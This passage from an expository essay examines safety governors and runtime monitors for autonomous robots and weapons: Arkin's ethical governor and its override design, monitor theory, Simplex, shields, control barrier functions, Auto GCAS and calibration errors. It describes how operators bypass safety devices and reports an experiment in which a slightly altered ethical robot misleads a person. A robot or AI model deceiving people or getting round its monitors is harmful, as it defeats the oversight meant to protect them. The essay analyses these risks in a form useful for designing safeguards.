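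His contrast with the steam age is only partly right. Even speed governors could annoy the people who used them. In 1934 a contributor to Commercial Motor, a British magazine for lorry and bus operators, complained that engine governors encouraged drivers to coast down hills out of gear. With the engine disconnected from the wheels, the governor could no longer limit the vehicle's speed. The writer disliked governors and offered no figures, but the claim is plausible.

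The safety valve is the clearer case. In the first half of the nineteenth century, steamboat captains on American rivers raced one another, and fast boats attracted passengers and freight. Higher boiler pressure made a boat faster, but the safety valve limited the pressure, so some crews tied the valve down or hung extra weights on it. Adding 50% more weight raises the pressure at which the valve opens by 50%, but it doesn't make the boiler any stronger.

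Boilers exploded often. In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* blew up as it left Cincinnati, killing more than a hundred people. By many accounts, its captain had kept the steam pressure high during a stop so that he could leave at speed. That July, Congress passed a law that required boiler inspections every six months and obliged crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, or face a $200 fine.

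The law was weak because it gave inspectors few standards to apply, boat owners paid them for each inspection, and a captain in mid-river could still adjust the safety valve however he liked. Boilers kept exploding. In 1852 Congress passed a new law that introduced federal inspectors, licences for engineers, pressure tests and a legal limit on working pressure. It also required a second safety valve in a locked enclosure, out of the crew's reach. Fewer people died in the years that followed, but the explosion of the *Sultana* in 1865 still killed more than a thousand.

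Matthias is therefore right that operators may want to defeat a safety device, but the problem was familiar long before robots, and it did not make control impossible. Congress reduced the problem by putting one valve out of the crew's control and sending inspectors who did not work for the owner. Matthias similarly proposes to Reisener and Lehr that independent outsiders should design and build the moral software, and that the public should be able to read it.

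Those outsiders would be hard to find. Congress had authority over steamboat owners, but an armed robot usually belongs to the state itself, and in wartime few states would let a foreign inspector lock part of a weapon. Matthias doubted that the conditions for acceptable war robots would ever be met, and he preferred an international ban modelled on the one for anti-personnel mines.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

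People also switch off safety devices without wanting to hurt anyone, usually because the devices get in the way. On the night of 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber self-driving car with a safety operator behind the wheel hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings on the crash in 2019.

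The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking. Uber had that system switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Uber's software could also brake, but its engineers had added a one-second delay, which they called "action suppression", before any emergency manoeuvre. The delay kept the car from braking violently when the software detected a hazard that wasn't there, as it sometimes did. During that second, the software was supposed to confirm the danger or the operator was supposed to take over.

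The investigators reconstructed the last seconds:

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classed her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | The software changed its classification several times, between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and failed to predict her path |
| 1.2 seconds | The software identified a bicycle in the car's path, and the one-second delay began |
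| 0.2 seconds | The delay ended, an alarm sounded and the car began to slow gently |
| 0 seconds | The car hit her at about 39 miles per hour |

The operator had been looking at her phone and took hold of the steering wheel a fiftieth of a second before the impact. The software sounded no alarm during the delay to make her look up. When the delay ended, full braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the software slowed the car only gradually, as Uber had designed it to.

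Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own emergency braking switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The results deserve some caution because Volvo was testing its own product, but the difference is large. The investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and kept Volvo's braking on.

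Uber had nothing to gain from hitting a pedestrian, but it wanted a car that drove smoothly and didn't brake for phantom obstacles, and it relied on a person to brake when the car failed to. Soldiers could easily treat a governor the same way. If it blocked nine lawful attacks for every unlawful one, they would see a faulty machine that endangered their comrades, and many decent officers would look for a way around it. The conflict that Matthias describes can therefore appear even if everyone involved wants to obey the law.

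### Arkin's safeguards

Arkin and colleagues expected people to want to overrule the governor, and they used the responsibility advisor to manage this. They started from Walzer, who accepts that a soldier or statesman might have to override the laws of war in the face of an "imminent catastrophe" and must then bear the guilt. Once people have decided to override the governor, Arkin and colleagues no longer consider the machine an autonomous robot but an extension of the soldiers who gave the command.

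The robot's weapons depend on a variable called Permission-To-Fire. The governor normally sets it, and an override reverses it:

| Governor's setting | Human override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | The robot cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | The robot can fire |
| May fire | No | The robot can fire |
| May fire | Yes | The robot cannot fire |

By design, one operator can stop an attack immediately from the console, without reading anything first. Arkin described this control to Communications of the ACM as a big red button with "don't shoot" on it.

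Permitting a blocked attack is much harder. Two authorised people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, must each send a separate coded message, in the right order. Neither message may come from the robot's own launching platform. The operator sees an explanation of each prohibition the attack might break and must tick off each one separately. The system then logs the override and notifies US military lawyers and international authorities. If an operator takes direct control of the weapon, the robot still warns of any violation, and the operator must pull the trigger a second time to confirm.

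Arkin and colleagues combine the governor's setting and the override with an exclusive-or, which gives "true" when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Taken literally, this is risky. Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator presses the red button, so the robot can't fire. A moment later the convoy moves next to a hospital and the governor changes its setting to "do not fire". If the operator's override is still on, it reverses the new setting, and the robot can fire.

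The different procedures for stopping and permitting suggest that the designers thought of them as separate commands, and a real system would have to keep them separate. One safe version is

Final permission = (G ∨ A) ∧ ¬S

where G is the governor's permission, A is the authorisation from two people and S is the stop button. With this formula, the stop button always wins.

Changes to the laws of war in the robot's memory require two-key permission, and the operator must accept in writing any changes made since their training. Whoever writes a rule and whoever translates it into code both take responsibility for it. Before authorising a mission, the operator reads expert ethicists' opinions of similar past missions and finally types their name to accept responsibility.

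These measures partly answer Matthias, since a steamboat captain didn't have to obtain a second signature or notify a lawyer before he tied down the valve. The measures would stop a single furious operator and leave a record that prosecutors could use. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that the message to military lawyers would "hopefully" discourage illegal attacks.

They do much less to restrain an army that wants a lenient governor. The operator and the superior belong to the same chain of command and want the same mission to succeed. The international authorities are the only outsiders who hear of an override, and Arkin and colleagues don't say who these authorities are or what power they would have to act.

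An army can also get the result it wants without any override. In the convoy scenario, a commander could raise the military necessity from 2 to 5 without a second person turning a key or the lawyers receiving a message. Lowering the certainty needed to identify a target, or writing a broader obligation to attack, would have a similar effect. All of these are ordinary steps in preparing a mission.

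It is also unclear whether the warnings change what people do. Arkin and colleagues tested the advisor with an experimenter playing an inexperienced user. In one mission, based on a news report about Taliban fighters in a cemetery, the advisor correctly displayed the obligation to attack the fighters and the prohibition on attacking near cultural property. In another, based on footage of a US helicopter crew ordered to kill a wounded man, it displayed the rules on prisoners and the wounded.

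The test confirmed that the right text appears on the screen. Later experiments would have to test whether reading it makes soldiers more likely to obey the law. These experiments are needed because people often accept on-screen text, such as terms and conditions, without reading it.

Arkin and colleagues also suggest a simpler option. They write that it "may be wise" to leave out the power to permit blocked attacks, so that the system can err only by failing to fire. This is the closest they come to the locked valve of 1852, and it seems the best of their safeguards. It would protect the governor from the robot's operators, but not from the owners of the robot's software.

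### How easily a good robot turns bad

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) examined how hard it would be for someone with access to an ethical robot's software to turn it against the people it is supposed to help. At the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, they used two small humanoid robots. One stood in for a person who had to choose between two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other had the answer and could help.

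The helper's "ethical layer" predicted the result of each action the robot could take and chose the one best for the person. The helper did nothing if the person walked towards the correct button, but if she walked towards the wrong one, it waved its arms and pointed to the other.

Vanderelst and Winfield then made a very small change to the way the software evaluated those results. With one version of the change, the robot competed with the person for the reward. With another, it misled her into pressing the wrong button, although it gained nothing from this. The rest of the program stayed the same, including the part that predicted what she would do. They concluded that the understanding a robot needs to help people also equips it to harm them.

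Their result doesn't apply directly to Arkin's governor, which blocks attacks and does not look for the best possible outcome. Someone who removed the governor would be left with whatever the controller proposed. But part of the lesson still applies, because an owner with bad intentions could misuse the information about hospitals and civilians that the governor needs to spare them.

In *The Dark side of Ethical Robots*, a blog post with almost the same title as the paper, Winfield (2016) still argues for building ethical robots because he thinks the benefits far outweigh the risks. He suggests that before a robot could use its ethical functions, it should have to contact a secure server, which would check it and issue a cryptographic "ticket".

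Some of his readers thought the experiment's results applied more to a simple program than to ethical robots in general. One suggested spreading the checks over several separate processors, with some wired directly to the motors, so that no single change could corrupt them all. Both measures would make hacking harder.

Authentication schemes would be less useful against a robot's owner, because a server can confirm only that the robot runs the rules its operator approved. If the army runs the server, it can approve whatever rules it likes. The joint paper is more pessimistic about such schemes than the blog post. In it, Vanderelst and Winfield wrote that authentication was unlikely to deter determined designers of unethical robots, and that preventing misuse was beyond the scope of engineering. They called for regulation backed by law, which is roughly what Congress adopted for steamboats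 after its first attempt.

### Whether any weapon in service has such a governor

As of October 2026, no armed force is publicly known to have fielded a weapon with Arkin's ethical governor or one modelled on it. When Communications of the ACM asked Arkin whether the Defense Department planned to use his design, he replied, "You have to ask them." He said researchers hand in a project and get "little or no feedback". The grant was smaller than any the department had previously given him, and he thought this might reflect its level of enthusiasm.

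Weapons that fire without a person deciding when are much older than Arkin's project. He and his colleagues mention land mines, cruise missiles and the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically. Such weapons can have limits on where, when or at what they fire, but those limits are far simpler than a program that checks each attack against the laws of war.

American policy has relied on people and procedures instead. The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. It also requires senior officials to review certain weapons before the military develops or fields them, but it does not require an ethical governor.

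Academics are still interested in the idea. The essay collection *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) includes an essay on responsible artificial intelligence in the Future Combat Air System, a European project for next-generation combat aircraft, and another titled "Engineering Moral Failure?".

An army could have built a governor without announcing it, since weapon software is usually secret. That secrecy would also make the governor hard for outsiders to trust. Someone who saw a drone hold its fire near a hospital couldn't tell whether the governor had blocked an attack or the controller had never proposed one, and couldn't check that the governor was still switched on the next day.

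## What a constraint monitor can guarantee

A robot's monitor can enforce only some kinds of rule, even if nobody has tampered with it, its evidence is correct and its rules mean what their authors intended. Computer scientists worked out which kinds by studying programs that supervise other programs, and much of what they found applies to robots.

### "Never" and "eventually"

A safety property is a rule that something must never happen, such as "the robot never drives into a person". A liveness property is a rule that something must eventually happen, such as "the robot eventually delivers the groceries".

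The exact definitions refer to runs. A run is the whole sequence of a system's actions, which may go on for ever.

- A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so by some definite point, after which nothing can make the run acceptable again.
- A rule is a liveness property if every run that has lasted a finite time, whatever happened in it, could still continue in a way that satisfies the rule.

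Once a robot has hit someone, careful driving afterward can't make that run collision-free. But if the groceries haven't arrived by noon, they may still arrive later. Many ordinary instructions, such as "deliver the groceries without hitting anyone", require the robot both to avoid something and to get something done.

### Monitors that can only halt

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider studied monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

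A monitor can't enforce a rule that a program can break at first and satisfy later. It has a record of the steps so far but not of the steps to come, and the program might end at any moment. If the record already breaks the rule, the monitor has to halt the program at once, even if the next step would have corrected the violation.

Schneider's example is a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it can't make the seller provide it, because the seller can do nothing and halting an idle program has no effect.

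A monitor also can't enforce every safety property by halting the program. For example, a rule that nobody waits more than 60 seconds for a shared printer is a safety property, because nothing that happens later can undo a 61-second wait. But halting the program doesn't prevent the violation, because time keeps passing. The monitor could enforce a limit of 60 program steps, because a halted program takes no more steps.

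Schneider's result also implies that a monitor that enforces a strict rule enforces every looser rule that follows from it. A monitor that forbids every action therefore enforces every safety property that a halted program satisfies. A delivery robot that never leaves its charging station will not run anyone over, so a safety guarantee does not show that a robot is useful.

### Monitors that insert and replace actions

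Schneider thought it made no material difference whether a monitor halted the program or substituted an acceptable step. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) showed that a monitor can enforce more rules if it can suppress the program's actions and insert actions of its own. The paper required the monitor to be sound, meaning everything it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning it does not change the effect of a run that already obeys it.

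The monitor holds actions back and releases them later. Suppose a rule requires any program that takes an action to eventually write a record for the auditors. The monitor intercepts each action but lets the program carry on as if the action had succeeded. When the program writes the record, the monitor releases the whole batch. If the record never comes, no action has had any outside effect, so the program hasn't broken the rule.

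Ligatti and colleagues proved that this method works for a class of rules they call infinite renewal properties. Under such a rule, an endless run is acceptable exactly when the run so far is acceptable at infinitely many points. The class includes every safety property, some liveness properties and some rules that are neither.

A monitor that holds back actions until together they satisfy a rule cannot enforce some useful rules, such as one requiring a program to eventually close every file it opens. A program with two files can always open one before closing the other, so there may never be a moment when both are closed and the monitor can release the actions it has held.

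The method also fails when an action has to take effect outside the monitor's control. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email. The monitor can't simulate sending it and hold back the real one until the reply arrives, because there will be no reply until the email is sent. Most of a robot's actions have the same problem. If the monitor holds back a command to turn left, the cameras will show that the robot hasn't turned.

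Insertion is more useful for machines. *Runtime Enforcement for Control System Security* applies it to networks of controllers that an attacker may have corrupted. Its monitors correct or suppress wrong commands, and insert commands when a controller fails to issue them correctly.

### "Do not injure" and "help the injured"

A monitor cannot enforce "do not injure" just by halting the robot, even though that rule is a safety property. Cutting power to the motors does not remove the robot's momentum, and a person can run into a robot that is standing still. A monitor can, however, enforce a narrower rule, such as "never drive so fast that you can't stop before the nearest obstacle". Obeying that rule prevents many injuries, provided the robot's designers have correctly worked out how it stops.

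"Help the injured" is a liveness property. If the delivery robot finds a man who has fallen on the pavement, halting the robot leaves him there. Adding a deadline, such as "call an ambulance within one minute", turns the rule into a safety property, but halting still doesn't enforce it because a halted robot misses the deadline.

A monitor with access to the robot's phone could insert the call itself. If the phone works, the monitor would then enforce the rule "the robot calls for help", but it couldn't guarantee that help arrives, because that depends on the ambulance service.

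Arkin's two governors differ in the same way. The military one can only block or alter attacks that the controller proposes, so it can't guarantee that the robot fulfils an obligation. The governor for Parkinson's patients and their caregivers can add its own actions, such as a spoken request to calm down.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers who build monitors for vehicles and aircraft mostly work with safety properties. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that a system can obey its limits now and still be certain to break them. A car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall, has not hit the wall yet but cannot stop in time.

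The monitor therefore needs a safe set, which contains only states from which the fallback can keep the machine within its limits. For the car, the fallback is to brake hard, and the safe set contains every combination of speed and distance from which braking stops it before the wall. If the car is in the safe set and starts braking, it stays in the set until it stops. Engineers call this property forward invariance. Because of it, a single check that the car is in the safe set guarantees that braking from that moment will keep it within its limits.

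The Simplex architecture combines a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can prove is safe with a simple one that engineers have analysed thoroughly. The complex controller drives until its next command would take the robot out of the safe set, and then the simple controller takes over. A warehouse robot might use a neural network to weave between the shelves and a short braking program as its fallback.

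Engineers need to verify only the monitor and the fallback, so they can replace the neural network every week without repeating that work. This matters most in fields with very strict standards. In commercial aviation, engineers must show that a design meets safety limits under any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would need more than 100,000 years to fly that many hours, so testing alone can't show that a design meets the limits.

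Hobbs and colleagues still advise against using such a monitor as a substitute for any confidence in the main controller. If the monitor has to override the controller every few seconds, the robot will do little work, and each override depends on the monitor being right. The architecture also requires a safe fallback, which does not exist in every situation.

### Shielding

A shield either removes unsafe actions before the controller chooses or replaces an unsafe action after the controller chooses it. It suits robots that choose from a short list of actions.

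Suppose the warehouse robot can go forward, turn left, turn right or wait. A forklift is approaching on the left, so the shield removes "turn left" and the controller chooses among the other three. The shield has to look more than one step ahead. If the aisle on the right is a dead end and the forklift is about to follow the robot into it, the shield also removes "turn right", because that move causes no immediate collision but leaves the robot no way out.

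Shields are particularly useful in reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Without a shield, the controller might have to hit forklifts several times before it learned to avoid them. Because a shield blocks such actions, the controller may never learn why they are bad, so the shield probably has to stay on after training.

A check made when the robot chooses an action can also miss problems that develop later, especially during a long action such as "carry this box to the loading bay". *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this in 1,000 randomised simulation trials. The supervisory layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, and simpler filters that checked actions only beforehand did equally well.

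The difference appeared when conditions changed during an action. The simpler filters detected none of the resulting violations, while the new layer, which kept monitoring, detected 61.3%. It reduced the share of cases in which the robot carried on unsafely from 100% to 22.2%, which is a large improvement but far from a guarantee.

### Control barrier functions

A Simplex monitor leaves the controller alone until the last moment and then takes over completely. A control barrier function lets the monitor intervene gradually, restricting the robot more as it gets closer to a limit.

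The method begins with a number, h, that measures how far the robot is from breaking the limit. It is positive inside the limit, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The monitor accepts a command only if

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The symbols mean the following:

- x is the robot's state, such as its position and speed.
- u is the command.
- f(x) is how the state would change if the command were zero.
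- g(x) is how the command changes the state.
- ∇h(x) is how steeply h changes with each part of the state, and the dot combines these slopes with the changes in the state. The whole left-hand side is therefore the rate at which h rises or falls.
- α is a function that the designer chooses. It is zero when h is zero and increases as h increases.

The inequality limits how fast the robot may approach the boundary. When the robot is far away, h may fall quickly, but at the boundary the right-hand side is zero, so h must not fall.

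Suppose a warehouse robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a shelf. Its distance from the shelf is d, and the command u is its speed towards it. Then h = d − 0.5, and h falls at the rate u. If the designer sets α(h) equal to h per second, the inequality becomes

u ≤ d − 0.5

| Distance from the shelf | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 3 m | 2.5 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 |

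If the controller always proposes 2 metres per second, the monitor leaves the command unchanged until the robot is 2.5 metres from the shelf, then slows the robot smoothly. When a robot has several motors, many commands may satisfy the inequality, and the monitor usually picks the one closest to what the controller proposed.

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), Singletary, Cohen and colleagues reported testing a system based on this theory on a modified F-16 fighter. They believe it was the first such test on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. Their system, Guardrails, repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. It then mixes the pilot's commands with those of the manoeuvre, using a weight between 0 (the pilot has full control) and 1 (the manoeuvre has full control).

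This mixing replaces the usual calculation, which uses the inequality, because the slopes of the safety function are very demanding to compute for a system as complicated as an aircraft. The team flew 14 test scenarios over five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California, with limits that included altitude, the forces on the aircraft and the edges of a permitted area. Singletary and colleagues report that the pilot deliberately tried to break these limits and the system kept the aircraft within them every time.

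Fourteen scenarios are too few to show that failures are rare, but deliberate attempts to break the limits are a much harder test than ordinary flying.

### When the model is wrong

All three designs depend on a model of how the robot moves. A calculation for a robot that must stop before an obstacle shows what happens if that model is wrong.

The robot travels at 2 metres per second. Its brakes begin to work 0.1 seconds after the monitor triggers, and then slow it by 4 metres per second every second. The distance it needs is

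vt + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t is the delay and a is the braking rate. This gives 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 metres. The designers therefore set the monitor to trigger 0.7 metres from an obstacle.

If the floor is wet, the brakes might slow the robot by only 2 metres per second every second. The robot then needs 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 metres to stop, but the monitor still triggers 0.7 metres from the obstacle. The robot covers 0.2 metres before the brakes act, which leaves 0.5 metres for braking. It reaches the obstacle at √(v² − 2as) = √(4 − 2), or about 1.4 metres per second, where s is the remaining distance.

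| Actual braking | Distance needed | Speed at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 0.7 m | 0 |
| 3 m/s² | 0.87 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | 1.2 m | 1.4 m/s |
| 1 m/s² | 2.2 m | 1.7 m/s |

The monitor's logic worked, and it triggered exactly where its designers intended. A mathematical proof that the robot always stops in time would still be correct for the robot in the model, but the guarantee applies to the real robot only as far as the model describes it accurately.

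The model can also leave something out. The calculation assumes that the obstacle stands still. A person walking towards the robot at 1 metre per second would cover 0.6 metres in the 0.6 seconds the robot takes to stop on a dry floor, so the monitor would have to trigger at 1.3 metres.

Hobbs and colleagues suggest using a model that predicts a range of possible behaviour instead of a single outcome. If the braking rate could be anything from 2 to 4, the monitor should trigger at 1.2 metres. This restores the guarantee for a stationary obstacle, but on a dry floor the robot will stop half a metre earlier than necessary. A designer who allows for ice, worn tyres and running children may end up with a robot that hardly moves in a busy warehouse.

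### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

This trade-off also applies to the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which has been in service since 2014. It works much like a Simplex monitor with a human pilot as the main controller. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the aircraft until the wings are level and pulls up.

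Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory, in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. Neither figure has a date, so the current total may be higher. Both organisations helped to create the system, and each save depends on someone's judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, though that is easy to judge when the pilot is unconscious in a steep dive.

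The laboratory also states that 75% of F-16 fatalities come from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. If both figures are right, the system could prevent almost three-quarters of all F-16 fatalities. But the 98% figure describes what the system can do, and checking it against experience would require knowing how many aircraft have hit the ground with the system working.

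Individual losses can be hard to classify. In December 2020 an F-16 crashed in a Michigan forest at night, killing its pilot, Captain Durwood Jones. Air Combat Command (2021) found that he had become disoriented and failed to recover. It also reported that he had been realigning the navigation system in flight, and listed a degraded GPS signal as a contributing factor.

These findings don't show whether Auto GCAS was working, so the crash isn't good evidence for or against it. The circumstances are still worrying, because a system that compares an aircraft's path with the terrain relies on accurate navigation data.

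The designers worried at least as much about unnecessary interventions. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the F-16 had six previous warning systems, which often sounded too early. Pilots ignored them or switched them off, and the accident rate per flight hour did not change. Warnings also couldn't help a pilot who had passed out.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* therefore ranks avoiding nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. This order makes sense if pilots switch off a system that annoys them. Edwards Air Force Base reported changes since 2010 to the path predictions, automatic recoveries and altitude margins, intended to protect pilots in more situations and reduce nuisance activations.

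Auto GCAS's saves are good evidence that a monitor can work outside the laboratory. They would be more informative alongside the rate of nuisance activations per flight hour, because a system that constantly interrupted its pilots could achieve the same saves. Auto GCAS also has an easier task than an ethical governor, because pilots almost never want to hit the ground and altitude is far easier to measure than the military value of a convoy.

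### Enforcing social and ethical rules

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, April 2026) describes SLEEC@run.time, a system designed to enforce rules that are harder to express as distances and speeds. SLEEC stands for "social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural".

They designed nine rules for a humanoid robot that helps people with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. The rules cover exercise, meals and the privacy of patients' data. Each has a default response, and seven of the nine also have exceptions that begin with "unless". The rule for exercise sessions works like this:

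| Condition, if every condition above it also holds | What the robot should do |
|---|---|
| The patient is not exercising | Wait one minute, then show the next exercise |
| The patient did fewer repetitions than expected | Encourage the patient |
| The robot has already encouraged the patient | Ask on its screen how the patient wants to continue |
| The exercises have caused a physical problem | Suspend the session and alert a nurse |

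SLEEC@run.time turns sensor readings into conditions such as "the patient is not exercising". It passes these to a formal model of the rules, written as an abstract state machine, which determines the required response. It then converts the response into tasks and sends them to the robot's software, where they override earlier plans. SLEEC@run.time can therefore add actions as well as forbid them, but it relies on the robot's software to carry out the tasks it sends.

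To test it, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 cases with random combinations of conditions and listed the correct response to each. They ran the test program on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot with a modest computer, and the enforcement software on a separate workstation connected by Wi-Fi. The test program simulated what the robot perceived and did, so the TurtleBot did not have to recognise a tired patient or deliver a meal.

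The system gave the expected response in all 750 cases. On average, the response arrived 76.1 milliseconds after conditions changed, with a range of 63 to 104 milliseconds. That is fast enough for deciding whether to encourage someone, but in the stopping example, a robot moving at 2 metres per second would travel another 15 centimetres in that time.

In 5,500 further tests on 110 artificial rule sets, doubling the number of clauses roughly quadrupled the time needed to evaluate the rules. This shouldn't matter much in practice, since the largest published set that De Sanctis and colleagues used for comparison would take about 15 milliseconds to evaluate.

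The perfect score shows that the software follows its rules, but not that it behaves ethically. If a patient completes every repetition and then feels chest pain, the second condition in the table is false, so the rule never checks the fourth, and the robot shows the next exercise after a minute. The test would count this as correct. De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's main program, outside these rules, should handle severe physical problems.

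In interviews, four academics who had published on such rules reviewed the set and suggested changes, but no patients or nurses took part.

The team also demonstrated the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid robot made by PAL Robotics. ARI displayed an exercise and asked the user how to continue, as the rule required. The prototype does not yet support time limits, which one of the mealtime rules needs. Under that rule, the robot must gently try to wake a sleeping patient and alert a nurse if the patient is not awake within five minutes.

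## When the evidence is wrong or missing

A constraint monitor can apply every rule correctly and still permit a disaster if its evidence is wrong. Neither Arkin's scenarios nor the rehabilitation robot's tests covered this problem, because the designers supplied the facts in both.

### A hospital missing from the map

Suppose doctors opened a field hospital in an old warehouse last week, and nobody has added it to an armed drone's map. An enemy convoy parks outside, within a kill zone. The drone identifies the convoy through its camera, but the hospital appears only as a warehouse roof. Arkin's evidence generator would record that the target is a convoy, that the robot has identified it and that it is inside the kill zone, but would record nothing about a hospital.

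The prohibition on attacking hospitals might have this logical form:

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetNearHospital

The second statement isn't on the blackboard, so the formula doesn't evaluate to true and the prohibition doesn't block the attack. An obligation to engage convoys does evaluate to true. The search for a release position then avoids only the hospitals in the drone's data, so it may choose a position that destroys this hospital.

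This is an inference from the algorithm Arkin's group published, and neither the funeral nor the convoy scenario tests it. The algorithm lets an attack proceed if every active prohibition evaluates to false. The published description has no value for "unknown" and no step that checks whether the drone has looked for hospitals, though a programmer could add both.

The inference relies on the closed-world assumption, under which a program treats any statement it can't find or derive as false. This works well for an airline timetable because the airline lists every flight it runs. If the timetable shows no Tuesday flight from Leeds to Lima, a passenger can conclude that there isn't one. But a military map doesn't list every hospital, so a program can't conclude that a building isn't a hospital just because the map doesn't mark it as one.

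Elsewhere in Arkin's design, the same assumption makes the drone more cautious. The drone does not fire without evidence both that it has identified the target and that an obligation applies. Missing evidence leads to an attack only when the missing fact would have triggered a prohibition.

A stricter rule would permit the attack only if the drone had positively established that no hospital stood within range of the blast. The two rules differ in one case:

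| What the drone has established | Ordinary prohibition | Rule requiring proof of absence |
|---|---|---|
| There is a hospital nearby | Blocks | Blocks |
| There is no hospital nearby | Does not block | Does not block |
| Neither | Does not block | Blocks |

The stricter rule also blocks legitimate attacks. Suppose a drone proposes 1,000 attacks, 20 of them near a hospital, and its data include 15 of those hospitals. The ordinary prohibition doesn't block the attacks near the other five. Under the stricter rule, the drone must search each area first. Suppose smoke, trees and bad camera angles prevent it from completing the search in 30% of the 980 cases with no hospital, and it overlooks one of the five unmapped hospitals. The stricter rule then protects four more hospitals but blocks 294 attacks with no hospital nearby, or about 74 for each additional hospital protected.

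Needless refusals seem acceptable when the weapon is a bomb, particularly since the drone can often fly round and search again. But a commander who sees 294 of them has a strong reason to override the governor.

Following the stricter rule is less disruptive for a delivery robot. Many mobile robots keep a map that divides the ground into small squares and marks each one as free, occupied or unknown. The delivery robot could use this map to travel at full speed only where its laser has confirmed that the squares ahead are free. It would deliver groceries a little later because it would slow down at every blind corner.

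### Why half the people flagged are not combatants

Evidence can also be present and wrong. Imagine a drone over a town where 5% of the people it sees are combatants. Its classifier, the software that sorts people into combatants and others, recognises 95% of combatants and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If the drone sees 2,000 people, the results look like this:

| | Flagged as combatants | Not flagged | Total |
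|---|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Others | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |

The classifier flags 190 people, half of them civilians. It rarely misclassifies a civilian, but civilians outnumber combatants in the town 19 to 1, so even a low error rate produces many false flags.

In general, the share of flags that are correct is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

where p is the share of combatants among the people seen, s is the share of combatants the classifier recognises and f is the share of other people it wrongly flags. With s at 95% and f at 5%, the result depends heavily on where the drone is flying:

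| Combatants among the people seen | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 1% | 16% |

If engineers tested this classifier on equal numbers of soldiers and civilians, 95% of its flags would be correct. On a street where 1% of people are combatants, about five out of six of its flags would be wrong. For 95% of its flags to be correct in the town, it would have to flag only about one civilian in 380 instead of one in 20.

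The same arithmetic applies to soldiers. If a sentry recognises combatants as well as the classifier does and wrongly suspects one civilian in 20, half the people he suspects in that town will also be civilians.

### How much a certainty score is worth

Arkin's governor compares a certainty score with a threshold. The software assigns this score to one person, and the score may not match how often the software is right. A score of 0.95 is different from the 95% in the town example, which describes how the classifier performs on a whole group of combatants.

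If the scores are well calibrated, about 90% of the people who receive a score of 0.9 are combatants. If the classifier is overconfident, the share might be only 60%. A governor with a threshold of 0.9 would still accept everyone with that score as an identified target, and its rules would not detect the error.

Engineers can measure calibration by comparing the scores with the correct answers for a large set of images, then adjust the scores. The adjustment is reliable only in conditions similar to those in the images. Scores that were accurate in a desert camp, where most people were soldiers, may be far too high in a market.

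Raising the threshold usually reduces false identifications, but the drone also misses more real combatants. A higher threshold doesn't help much if the classifier gives its worst mistakes very high scores. In Arkin's design, people set the threshold before the mission, but the share of combatants may change from one street to the next.

A second look raises the share of correct flags in the town from 50% to 95% if the errors in the two looks are independent and the drone counts only people it has flagged both times. But a man carrying a pipe may look like a man with a rifle from every angle, in which case the second look would repeat the first mistake.

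### When the controller and the monitor share a sensor

A monitor can catch the controller's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones. Both can make the same mistake in a common-cause failure, where a single fault makes several parts fail together. If mud on the delivery robot's only camera hides a pedestrian, the controller proposes full speed and the monitor detects no person within three metres, so it allows the command.

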